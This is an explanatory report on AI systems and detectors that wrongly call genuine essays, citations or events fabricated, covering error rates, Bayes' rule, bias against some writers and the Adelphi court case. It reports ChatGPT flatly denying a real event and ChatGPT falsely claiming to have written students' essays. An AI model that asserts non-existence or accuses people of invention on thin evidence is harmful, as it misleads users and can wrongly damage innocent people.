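# When AI systems wrongly accuse users or sources of fabrication

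## What a false accusation of fabrication is, and how its frequency is counted

People now use AI systems to judge whether a student wrote an essay, whether a cited paper exists and whether a reported event took place. Some of these judgments wrongly treat something genuine as fake. At Adelphi University in New York, detection software flagged a student's history essay as machine-written. A judge later ordered the university to expunge its finding against him, Newsday reported. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, rechecked 939 citations that an earlier automated audit had called phantoms and traced none of them to an invented reference. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT answered a question about the raid with "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

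Fabrication, in what follows, means something presented as genuine that was in fact invented, or text that a person presents as their own though a machine wrote it. A false accusation is a verdict that something genuine is fabricated. Statisticians call this a false positive. A system can also make the opposite mistake and pass a fake as genuine, which is a missed fabrication (a false negative). Together with the two ways of being right, that makes four possible outcomes:

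| | The item is fabricated | The item is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **The system calls it fabricated** | Correct flag | False accusation |
| **The system calls it genuine** | Missed fabrication | Correct acceptance |

A flag is only the system's output, before any person has decided the matter.

Three rates summarise the table, each with a different denominator. The detection rate is the share of fabricated items that the system labels fabricated. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it labels fabricated. The base rate is the share of all judged items that are actually fabricated, and it does not depend on the system.

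İlter's recheck gives all four counts for a real case. A first automated pass over 9,012 references flagged 49 as possibly invented. Closer checking confirmed 5 of those and found 8 more the pass had missed. That leaves 44 false accusations and 8,955 correct acceptances, if the four references İlter could not settle count as genuine. The detection rate was 5 in 13, or 38%, the false-positive rate was 0.5%, and the base rate was 0.14%.

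The operator of such a system can usually trade one error for the other by changing the score at which it flags an item. A full assessment therefore has to measure separately how well the system tells fake items from genuine ones (its sensitivity) and how readily it flags items (its criterion). No setting removes both errors if fake and genuine items overlap. Schnell (2026) illustrates this in *Who Wrote This?* with an imaginary detector that uses the exact likelihood of every possible essay coming from a person and from a machine. Even this detector errs on some essays, because they could have come from either.

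### Abstention, denial and accusation

Suppose a student asks a chatbot about a paper and the chatbot's search finds nothing. The chatbot might reply with an abstention ("I cannot verify this"), a denial ("this paper does not exist"), or an accusation ("you or your source made this up"). The empty search on its own justifies only the abstention.

When a system abstains, it makes a claim about its own knowledge, namely that it searched certain places and found nothing. The empty result is enough evidence for that claim.

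Concluding that something doesn't exist because a search didn't find it requires assuming that the search would have found it if it existed. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, and its reliability depends on how complete the searched list is. If a flight is missing from an airline's complete timetable, it is reasonable to conclude that there is no such flight. But indexes of scholarly papers have gaps, and a model's training data contain nothing after its knowledge cutoff. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) warns that a real but poorly indexed reference can get the same score as an invented one.

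Even researchers who set out to collect non-existent concepts have trouble being sure that they don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond to such concepts, and it counted a concept as non-existent if it was absent from a large web corpus. A later web search marked 4.6% of the collected concepts as existing. Removing them did not change the benchmark's findings, but a chatbot that used the same rule to deny that something exists could be wrong about one time in twenty.

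Some evaluations therefore score abstention and denial separately. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle questions that their sources cannot settle, a model gets credit for acknowledging that it lacks the information but not for asserting that the item does not exist, even if the assertion was true when the source collection ended. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia-style claims produced by a language model, includes a similar rule in its fact-checking prompt. The verdict "refuted" requires evidence that contradicts the claim, such as a different founding year. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is "insufficient".

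An accusation of fabrication claims that something does not exist and that somebody invented it. Showing that it does not exist does not establish that somebody invented it. A citation may match no paper because of a typing error or a damaged file, and the person who supplied it may have copied it in good faith. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which looked for hallucinated references in computing education papers, accordingly counted an entry only if repeated manual searches failed and the entry contained verifiably false bibliographic details. An entry that only lacked its authors did not count if the rest was correct and identified a real work.

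Accusations about essays are slightly different, since nobody doubts that the essay exists. Schnell lists the steps: the text resembles machine output, a machine produced it, this student used the machine, and the student broke a rule by doing so. Each step needs evidence that the one before does not provide. A detector can help with the first step and perhaps the second, but it cannot establish the last two from style alone. A student who used a permitted grammar tool, for example, may have broken no rule.

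Abstentions also complicate the counting, because they fit none of the four boxes. If a reference checker receives 100 real citations, accepts 36, rejects 4 and abstains on 60, its false-positive rate is 4% of all the citations but 10% of the 40 it judged. Both figures are correct, but a checker could reduce the first to zero by abstaining on everything, so that figure means little without the abstention rate.

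### What a flag is worth

The false-positive rate is the probability that a genuine item will be flagged. A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know the reverse, the probability that a machine wrote an essay given that it was flagged. Real World Data Science's *OpenAI’s text classifier won’t calm fears about AI-written homework* (2023) raised this problem about an early detector from OpenAI, whose two published rates did not directly give the probability the teacher needs.

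Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. In words, the probability that a flagged item is fabricated is the share of all items that are both fabricated and flagged, divided by the share of all items that are flagged, rightly or wrongly. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then:

P(fabricated, given a flag) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate checks 1,000 essays. If the base rate is 10%, machines wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 9 of the 900 human-written ones. A flagged essay is then 91% likely to be machine-written. If the base rate is 1%, the detector correctly flags 9 of the 10 machine-written essays and wrongly flags an average of 9.9 of the 990 human-written ones, so the probability drops to 48%.

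The number of falsely accused students was nearly the same in these two cases, but the number of correct flags fell sharply. With this detector, most flags are false when the base rate is below about 1.1%. A less accurate detector does much worse. Schnell works through an example with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, where only 16% of flags are correct at a 1% base rate.

The same arithmetic explains why nine in ten flags from İlter's first pass were wrong, even though its false-positive rate was only half a percent. Invented references were so rare that even a small error rate on genuine ones produced far more false flags than correct ones.

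Readers therefore need to know which error figure a study reports. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second model with web search rechecked 75 citations that the study's pipeline had classed as hallucinated, and classified 8 of them as real. The resulting 10.7% is the share of flags that were wrong. The false-positive rate would instead divide the number of wrong flags by the number of all real citations, and could be far lower or somewhat higher.

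The University at Buffalo, in a statement for ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, said that instructors need evidence beyond detection software to meet its standard for deciding cases, preponderance of evidence, which means more likely than not. A flag alone falls just short of that standard in the example with a 1% base rate, but would meet it easily with a 10% base rate. The teacher can't tell from the software's output which rate applies.

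Surveys give a rough idea of the base rate. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, cites a survey in which the share of UK undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If those were shares of essays, the chance that a flag was correct would have risen from 74% to 92% for the detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. But they are shares of students, and a student who did this once may have written everything else unaided. The base rate depends even more on which uses of AI are prohibited. The same survey found that 94% of undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work in some way, so a rule against any use would make the base rate much higher.

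The date of a text sometimes reveals the base rate of AI writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays that applicants had sent to an American public policy programme since 2020. For essays from before ChatGPT's release, the base rate was practically zero, so every flag was false, however good the detector. At its strictest setting, GPTZero flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of these essays, depending on the year. In 2025, the same setting flagged 29.4%. If the false-positive rate has not changed, at most about 1% of the 2025 flags are false.

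The percentage a detector displays usually cannot replace this calculation. Schnell asks what "98% AI-generated" would measure. It might be an estimated share of machine-like sentences, or a model score rescaled to look like a probability. Even a properly calibrated probability depends on the base rate in the collection used for calibration, which may be very different from the one in a particular classroom.

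### Repeated checks and the people they fall on

A student submits many essays, and each one can be falsely flagged. If the false-positive rate is *f* and the errors are independent, the chance that an honest writer gets at least one flag over *n* essays is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Northern Illinois University, in its guidance on detectors, assumes that a first-year student writes ten essays. At a 1% false-positive rate, that student has about a 10% chance of being flagged during the year. At the same pace over a four-year degree, the student would write forty essays and have a 33% chance of being flagged at least once.

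The admissions data can be used to check this formula because each applicant submitted about five essays. At its loosest setting, which also counts texts it labels a mixture of human and machine writing, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020. If the errors were independent, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged, and the actual figure was 6.4%. Isley and colleagues also found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants. Independence is therefore a decent approximation for this detector and these applicants.

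The independence assumption is a poor one when errors cluster in the same writers. In an invented example with the same 1% average, 95% of honest students write in a way that draws a false flag 0.5% of the time, and the other 5% write in a way that draws one 10.5% of the time. Over forty essays each, 22% of all honest students get at least one false flag, fewer than the 33% under independence. But although the average rate is still 1%, 99% of the smaller group get at least one, and a typical member gets about four.

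False positives probably cluster by writer to some extent, because detectors respond to style and people carry their style from one essay to the next. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared academic manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions in which professional editors had polished the wording but left the content unchanged. On texts from before ChatGPT, editing cut the false-positive rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

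Language can matter more than any of this. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one publicly available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. A student who writes their own essays in Kazakh and has them checked by that detector will probably be wrongly flagged on the first essay of their degree.

Clustering also changes how likely a flag is to be correct. In the invented case, with a 1% base rate and a 90% detection rate in both groups, a flagged essay is 65% likely to be machine-written if it comes from the large group, but 8% likely if it comes from the small group. A disciplinary office that sees four flags against one person will also be tempted to treat them as four separate pieces of evidence, when they may all come from one habit of style.

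## How AI-writing detectors work and how often they flag human writing

An AI-writing detector gives a text a score and flags the text if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors compute the score either by measuring how predictable the text is to a language model or by using a classifier, a program trained on many examples of human and machine writing. Each method uses only the text, without any record of how it was written.

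### Scoring how predictable a text is

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). When a model writes, it mostly picks tokens to which it gave a high probability. People pick improbable ones more often. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a text are on average. For a text of N tokens, d₁ to d_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁) )

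Calculating a text's perplexity means taking the logarithm of each token's probability given everything before it, averaging these logarithms, reversing the sign and exponentiating. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) leaves out the last step and calls the result entropy. Both measures rank texts in the same order.

Suppose a sentence begins "She drank", and a model assigns the next four words, "a cup of tea", probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.05, and the perplexity of the four words is the fourth root of 1/0.05, or about 2.1. If the last word is instead "rainwater", with a probability of 0.0005, the perplexity rises to about 11.9. A detector that flags everything below 5 would flag the first sentence and pass the second, though a person could easily have written either. One odd word matters much less in a full essay, because perplexity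 is averaged over hundreds of tokens.

The right threshold depends on the kind of text. In a corpus of Czech news, magazines and books, Al Ali and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.30 for human texts and 2.14 for imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scores in each group roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation just under 0.3. A threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 98% of the machine texts and wrongly flag about 2% of the human ones. But abstracts of Czech university theses from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had an average entropy of only 2.34, so the same threshold would flag about 85% of them.

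Poorly set thresholds may explain some of the most alarming results in this field. Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors, at their standard settings, on manuscripts that non-native English writers had produced before ChatGPT. The four simplest predictability detectors flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts. Because the test included only human writing, it can't show whether the same detectors would separate human from machine writing at a better threshold.

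Newer detectors are designed to correct for genre and topic. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks whether they lower its probability, as they tend to do when a machine wrote it. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a baseline computed from two language models, so that an unusual subject doesn't make a text look human. In the same test by Park and colleagues, Binoculars flagged almost none of the human-written manuscripts. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well Binoculars detects machine-written text.

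### Classifiers trained on examples

To build a classifier, developers collect texts known to be written by humans or machines and train a neural network until its output is close to 1 for machine writing and close to 0 for human writing. They don't choose a measure such as perplexity in advance. The detector then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score reaches the threshold, often 0.5.

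According to the research group Epoch AI, three leading commercial detectors work differently. Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies over the text. Pangram's makers also use hard-negative mining, in which they look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier.

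In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) raised the threshold for flagging text as AI-written from 0.1 to 0.9. GPTZero's false-positive rate stayed at 0.7%, which means hardly any human passages scored between those two values. Originality.ai's false-positive rate fell from 0.3% to 0.1%, but the share of Claude Opus 4 text it missed rose from 30% to 42%.

A classifier can pick up any difference between the human and AI texts it was trained on, including accidental ones. Al Ali and colleagues trained one on the Czech corpus. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of human texts from that corpus but 66% of the old thesis abstracts. It correctly accepted 72% of essays by Czech schoolchildren and 52% of essays by learners of Czech. The researchers traced this gap, which looked like bias against foreigners, to the non-breaking space, a typographical character that appeared only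 in the children's essays. When they replaced it with ordinary spaces, the classifier accepted only 42% of the children's essays.

Researchers disagree about whether classifiers avoid the weaknesses of perplexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that they mostly detect the same property, how typical a text is, which limits how far any design can avoid flagging typical human prose. Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations, of 0.2 or less on average, between entropy and the scores of the detectors they tested, one of them commercial. Even if the first view is right in theory, the rate of unavoidable false flags may be low in practice. Pangram flagged none of the 192 human résumés in Jabarian and Imas's study, although résumés are highly conventional.

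Unlike both other designs, watermark checks need the cooperation of the company whose model wrote the text. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. A person who doesn't know the key will pick about 100 favoured words in 200. If a text has 140, the odds of that happening by chance are roughly one in 100 million. A positive result is strong evidence that the words came from that model, but it can't show whether a student had it write the essay or only translate it. A negative result shows very little, since the text may come from a model without a watermark, or someone may have reworded it. OpenAI has held back such a tool, according to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). The company said it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve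 their writing, such as non-native speakers.

### Why some human writing looks machine-made

Limited vocabulary is the best-known cause of false positives. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors of the time on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false-positive rate was 61% for the TOEFL essays and 5% for the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (98%) were flagged by at least one detector. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) wrongly gives 98% as the rate of a single detector.

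To test whether vocabulary was responsible, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is harder to interpret, because more essays could have been flagged simply because a machine had rewritten them. That can't explain the first result, since fewer essays were flagged after machine editing.

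Learners also make mistakes, which push the score the other way because misspelt words are improbable. In English, Al Ali and colleagues found lower entropy in the TOEFL essays than in the American ones, 2.50 against 2.99. In Czech, which has far more word endings to get wrong, learners' essays had higher entropy than those of native schoolchildren, 3.48 against 3.19. Proficient learners of Czech scored 2.97. So as students learn to make fewer errors but keep to a simple vocabulary, their writing may look more like a machine's.

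Some genres leave any writer little room for unusual choices. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that part of the apparent bias against groups of writers may come from the conditions in which those groups usually write. Liang's comparison is open to this objection because TOEFL candidates learn set ways of organising their essays, and the eighth-graders differed from them in age and task as well as in first language.

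A formulaic personal style could have a similar effect, and some autistic writers have blamed theirs for false accusations. Chambers and Kelley ran an old OpenAI detector, built to recognise the 2019 model GPT-2, on some 60,000 Reddit posts. When they cut the posts to 300 words each, the detector flagged 1.7% of those from autism forums and 1.2% of those from general ones. The difference was statistically significant, but predictability doesn't explain it, since the posts from autism forums were slightly less predictable, as measured by perplexity. The researchers also had to infer who was autistic from where they posted.

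AI editing tools raise a different problem, because a machine has chosen some of the words. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015 and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero 38%. The researchers used the improved versions to represent honest use of AI assistance. This is a little unfair to the detectors, because the prompt asked the model to make the writing sound more human and didn't limit it to correcting grammar. Correcting a few spellings would presumably have much less effect. A flag on AI-edited text leads to a false accusation if someone concludes from it that a machine supplied the ideas.

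Human editing can also change detector scores, as Park and colleagues found with professionally edited manuscripts. Across more than 135,000 pairs of original and edited text, heavier editing generally went with larger score changes, and the changes were big enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors.

Short texts are risky to classify because an average over 40 words varies much more by chance than one over 800, and a classifier has less evidence to use. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of up to 3.3% for GPTZero and 2.5% for Pangram, depending on the genre. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. The false-positive rates come from only about 160 human passages, so a couple more or fewer errors would change them noticeably.

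A perplexity detector can flag famous texts as AI-written because its language model may have memorised them. If the model gives each next word of a well-known verse a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.05, lower than for almost anything a chatbot would write. Al Ali and colleagues found a milder effect in human-written Wikipedia and news articles, which had low entropy, probably because language models train on such pages. The best commercial products seem to have dealt with the problem. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,000 excerpts from old novels in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. With thresholds set to suit the genre, Pangram flagged none and GPTZero flagged about one in 200.

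### Asking a chatbot whether it wrote something

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. The Washington Post reported that he told the class by email that everyone would get an "X", for incomplete, and gave zeros to students whose essays ChatGPT identified as its own. One student brought him the timestamps from the online document where she had written her essay.

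The headline of Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023) overstated the outcome. Texas A&M University-Commerce said that nobody had failed the class or been kept from graduating over the matter. By then it had cleared several students, one had admitted using ChatGPT, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The Post reported that diplomas for this last group were on hold until they finished it. According to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023), the instructor later reversed his position.

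ChatGPT couldn't look the essays up because it had no searchable record of everything it had written for other people. It generated a plausible reply, as it does for any question. A language model does compute probabilities for the words a user pastes in, but an ordinary chat reply doesn't report them or compare them with a tested threshold, so the answer wasn't a perplexity score either. One student admitted that he had used ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that the method works, because a chatbot that labeled every essay as AI-written would also be right about every student who used AI.

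A newer chatbot can still be a poor detector. Karr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, alongside the commercial products. It flagged 47% of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written, and only 65% of the versions that Gemini had rewritten or written from scratch. A larger model might do better, but anyone relying on it would first need to measure its errors on texts of known origin, as with any detector.

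### What the makers of early detectors said

OpenAI released a classifier built to detect AI-written text in January 2023. According to the Post, the company warned that the tool was "not fully reliable" and mislabelled human text 9% of the time. At that rate, a class of 30 honest students would receive two or three false flags per assignment. OpenAI withdrew the tool within months.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already had, added an AI detector in April 2023. The company said the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human documents, counting only those in which it marked at least 20% of the text as AI-written. In a June 2023 post cited in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Turnitin put the rate for individual sentences at about 4%. The two figures are compatible, because a 4% rate means two wrongly highlighted sentences on average in a human-written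 essay of 50 sentences, far below the 20% threshold. A teacher who cites highlighted sentences as proof is therefore relying on the less accurate measurement.

According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin also reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Free tools could be much worse. *AI vs academia* tested detectors on 100 psychiatry and behavioural health papers from 2016 to 2018, and one free detector attributed a median of 27% of the text to AI.

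### Independent tests of current detectors

Jabarian and Imas ran the largest recent test covering a broad mix of genres. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four language models write counterparts of similar length and content. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of AI-generated pages among the sources that search engines cite, first checked its detectors on 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector flagged.

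| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by known writers | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts from RAID | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Isley and colleagues, "AI" label only | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |

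Across the first four tests, Pangram flagged none of the 2,993 human-written texts as AI-written. Its true false-positive rate would almost certainly be below about 0.1% if these texts were a random sample of human writing, but they aren't, and most come from public sources that a detector's developers could have used for training. The admissions essays are a better check in this respect because they were private, and Pangram did nearly as well on them.

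Older free detectors performed very poorly on the same material. A classifier based on RoBERTa, the model that also underlies OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, flagged 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test at a threshold of 0.5. A student who checks an essay with a free online detector may learn nothing about how a commercial product will score it.

Originality.ai's results varied widely between tests. Jabarian and Imas found that it rarely flagged human writing but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. In Epoch AI's test a year later, it missed only one of 297 passages that newer models had written from a basic prompt, but it flagged 10% of the human fiction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that it tended to label texts as AI-written. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different versions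 of the detector, or that it had a different balance between missing AI writing and flagging human writing. A detector's false-positive rate can therefore change even when its users haven't changed any settings.

### Whether non-native writers still get more false flags

The gap that Liang and colleagues found has shrunk, and in some tools nobody has found one recently, but it hasn't disappeared everywhere. Al Ali and colleagues ran the commercial detector Plagramme on the original 2023 essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays (about 21 of 91), compared with an earlier average of 61%, and none of the American ones. Low perplexity doesn't seem to be the reason this time, since Plagramme's scores barely correlated with entropy. On Czech essays, it flagged 2% of those by learners and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

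The best evidence on GPTZero comes from the admissions essays, where Isley and colleagues found no gap in false flags for international applicants or for applicants who had to submit scores from English tests such as the TOEFL. They don't report these comparisons for Pangram, but its overall rate of false flags was too low for a large gap to be likely. A little over half of the applicants in 2025 were international. If that was also true before ChatGPT, Pangram's rate for international applicants' essays can't have been much above 0.2%. These applicants were graduates with time to polish their essays, so the results may not hold for a teenager writing in a second language under exam conditions.

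Studies that cover more tools still find differences. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites work by Stowe and colleagues (2026) in which sixteen detectors were more likely to label essays by English learners as machine-written. *Who Writes What* (2025) found that writers' level of English consistently affected detectors' accuracy. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, also reports a disadvantage for non-native authors. He tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on abstracts from 72 articles, half of them by authors in countries where English is not widely spoken, and on AI-improved versions of those abstracts. With only 36 articles per group, a few texts can greatly change the results.

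*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites evidence from a larger dataset that a carefully built detector need not have this bias, and the current results fit that view. Whether a learner faces a higher risk depends on which detector the school uses, and findings about one product do not reliably apply to another.

### Why vendors' figures differ from independent ones

The choice of test texts can account for most of the difference, as a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in April 2025 that it "did no better than a coin toss". Independent testing put its accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%, according to FTC findings quoted by National Law Review. Workado had said that it built the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries,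 but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

An accuracy of 53% doesn't determine the false-positive rate. If half of the test texts were human-written, the detection rate was only six percentage points higher than the false-positive rate. The tool might have flagged 56% of machine texts and 50% of human ones, or 10% and 4%. Either way, a flag would be weak evidence that a text was machine-written.

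The commission approved its final order on 28 August 2025, Frankfurt Kurnit reports. Workado may no longer make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and it had to write to its customers about the settlement. It did not formally admit wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop. The order restricts the company's advertising and sets no minimum accuracy for detectors in general.

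A vendor and a tester can honestly report different rates for the same product if they count different verdicts as flags. Pangram sometimes returns "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Isley and colleagues found that 0.2% of applicants in 2020 had at least one essay with a plain AI verdict, while 6.3% had at least one with either an AI or a mixed verdict. For 2022 the figures were 0.5% and 11.9%. ChatGPT came out a day before the 2022 deadline, so a few applicants might have used it, but it is very unlikely that one in nine did. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for an accusation can't rely on an error rate measured for the plain AI verdict.

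Vendors also tend to test texts written entirely by humans or entirely by machines, while people increasingly submit a mix of the two. Karr and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on 336 abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, without knowing which authors had used AI. Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. The rates varied sharply by subject, with Pangram flagging 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or their prose may look more machine-like. The second explanation is less likely because none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in the same fields were flagged, but it remains possible if writing styles have changed since then.

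New language models mostly affect how often detectors miss AI writing, rather than how often they flag human writing. Epoch AI gave three 2026 models five samples of an author's work and asked them to imitate the style, and the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results. A vendor may respond by retraining the detector or lowering its threshold, and either can change how often it flags human writing. A published error rate therefore applies to a particular version, which the vendor can replace without notice.

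### How much the best detectors can be trusted

The best detectors are more accurate than their reputation from 2023 suggests. Several groups of researchers have tested Pangram and GPTZero on human writing from before ChatGPT, and both almost never flagged it. They also caught almost everything that models wrote from simple prompts. Most teachers would do worse without such tools. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, and the officers ranked an AI essay as more machine-like than a human one about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some people can match the software. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five people who used language models daily made one error between them on 300 articles. But few schools have five such readers available, and banning detectors would leave many accusations based on a teacher's hunch.

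FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026) argues against using detectors to judge individuals. Its researchers, at the University of Florida, found that a simple adjustment to a language model left commercial detectors unable to tell its writing from a person's. Such failures change who gets flagged, even if they appear to harm no honest writer. When Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written and AI-improved abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to evade detection, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, StealthGPT, so the outcome depends on the tools involved. Where evasion works, a student who submits a disguised AI-written essay escapes detection, while one who openly asks a chatbot to tidy up a draft may be flagged.

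Evasion also makes each flag less reliable, because the detector catches fewer machine-written essays while flagging just as many human-written ones. Suppose that 10% of essays are machine-written and the detector flags 0.7% of human-written ones. By Bayes' rule, a flag is 94% likely to be correct if the detector catches 98% of machine-written essays, but only 39% likely if humanizers have cut that to 4%.

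The leading products also disagree about individual texts more often than their low error rates might suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and half human. GPTZero gave a different verdict on 118, of which Pangram had labelled 108 AI-written. Given how rarely Pangram flags old human writing, many of these 108 were probably machine-written articles that GPTZero missed. But a journalist who denied using AI for one of the disputed articles could cite one detector, and an accuser could cite the other. Neither detector can provide the kind of proof that a plagiarism checker does when it finds the copied source.

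## What happens to people whose own writing is flagged

A flag affects a writer only if someone acts on it. The most detailed public record of what can happen next comes from a New York case in which Orion Newby challenged in court Adelphi University's finding that AI had written his history essay.

### From a Turnitin score to a court order

Newby, who has been diagnosed with Level 2 autism, started at Adelphi in August 2024 and joined its support programme for students with autism and related conditions. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), recounts that Newby submitted the essay on 7 November after working on it with a tutor from the programme. Ten days later his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero. The two met on 20 November, and Oelze filed a misconduct report the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100% and concluding that AI had produced the essay. Newsday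 reported that the university also considered it "too advanced" for a first-year student.

The two sides describe the meeting differently. Newby says he denied using the writing assistant Grammarly to write the essay. Oelze reported that Newby said AI had not fabricated the essay but that he did use Grammarly. Both accounts could be accurate, because Grammarly can correct spelling and grammar as well as generate text.

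Newby objected in writing at once. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and he reported that both detectors gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. On 3 December Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified him of a violation and gave him 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop or be blocked from registering for courses. This surprised Oelze, who had expected Lacombe's office to reach its own decision. He told Newby by email that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again", and encouraged him to contest it. Newby asked for an appeal on 5 December. Lacombe refused two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed Oelze's evidence and found it sufficient.

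Newby's penalty was only a workshop, but his parents learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. They hired a lawyer, and Newby sued in July 2025. On 28 January 2026 Marber annulled both the finding and the refusal of his appeal as "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from his record but did not grant his request for a tuition refund.

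### What the judge reviewed

Marber sits in the New York State Supreme Court in Nassau County, which despite its name is a trial court. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* points out that several news outlets wrongly called the case federal. Newby used a state procedure called Article 78, in which the judge asks only whether the school had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. She doesn't decide afresh whether the student cheated.

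Adelphi failed on both counts. Marber held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation and the decisions based on it. The university had also given Newby no chance to consult an adviser of his choice, and Lacombe had not considered the two favourable detector results. Lacombe had issued the original determination and then handled the appeal, which Marber thought made the right to appeal meaningless. Marber also rejected Adelphi's argument that only its academic integrity code applied, and not the conduct code that promises students an adviser.

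Her use of the email is open to question. Newby's lawyers called it a disavowal, but Oelze was mainly complaining about the procedure and did not plainly say he had changed his mind about the essay. The ruling probably doesn't depend on this, since a court can annul a university's decision solely because the university didn't follow its own rules. The law firm LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* also presents the case as one about fair process.

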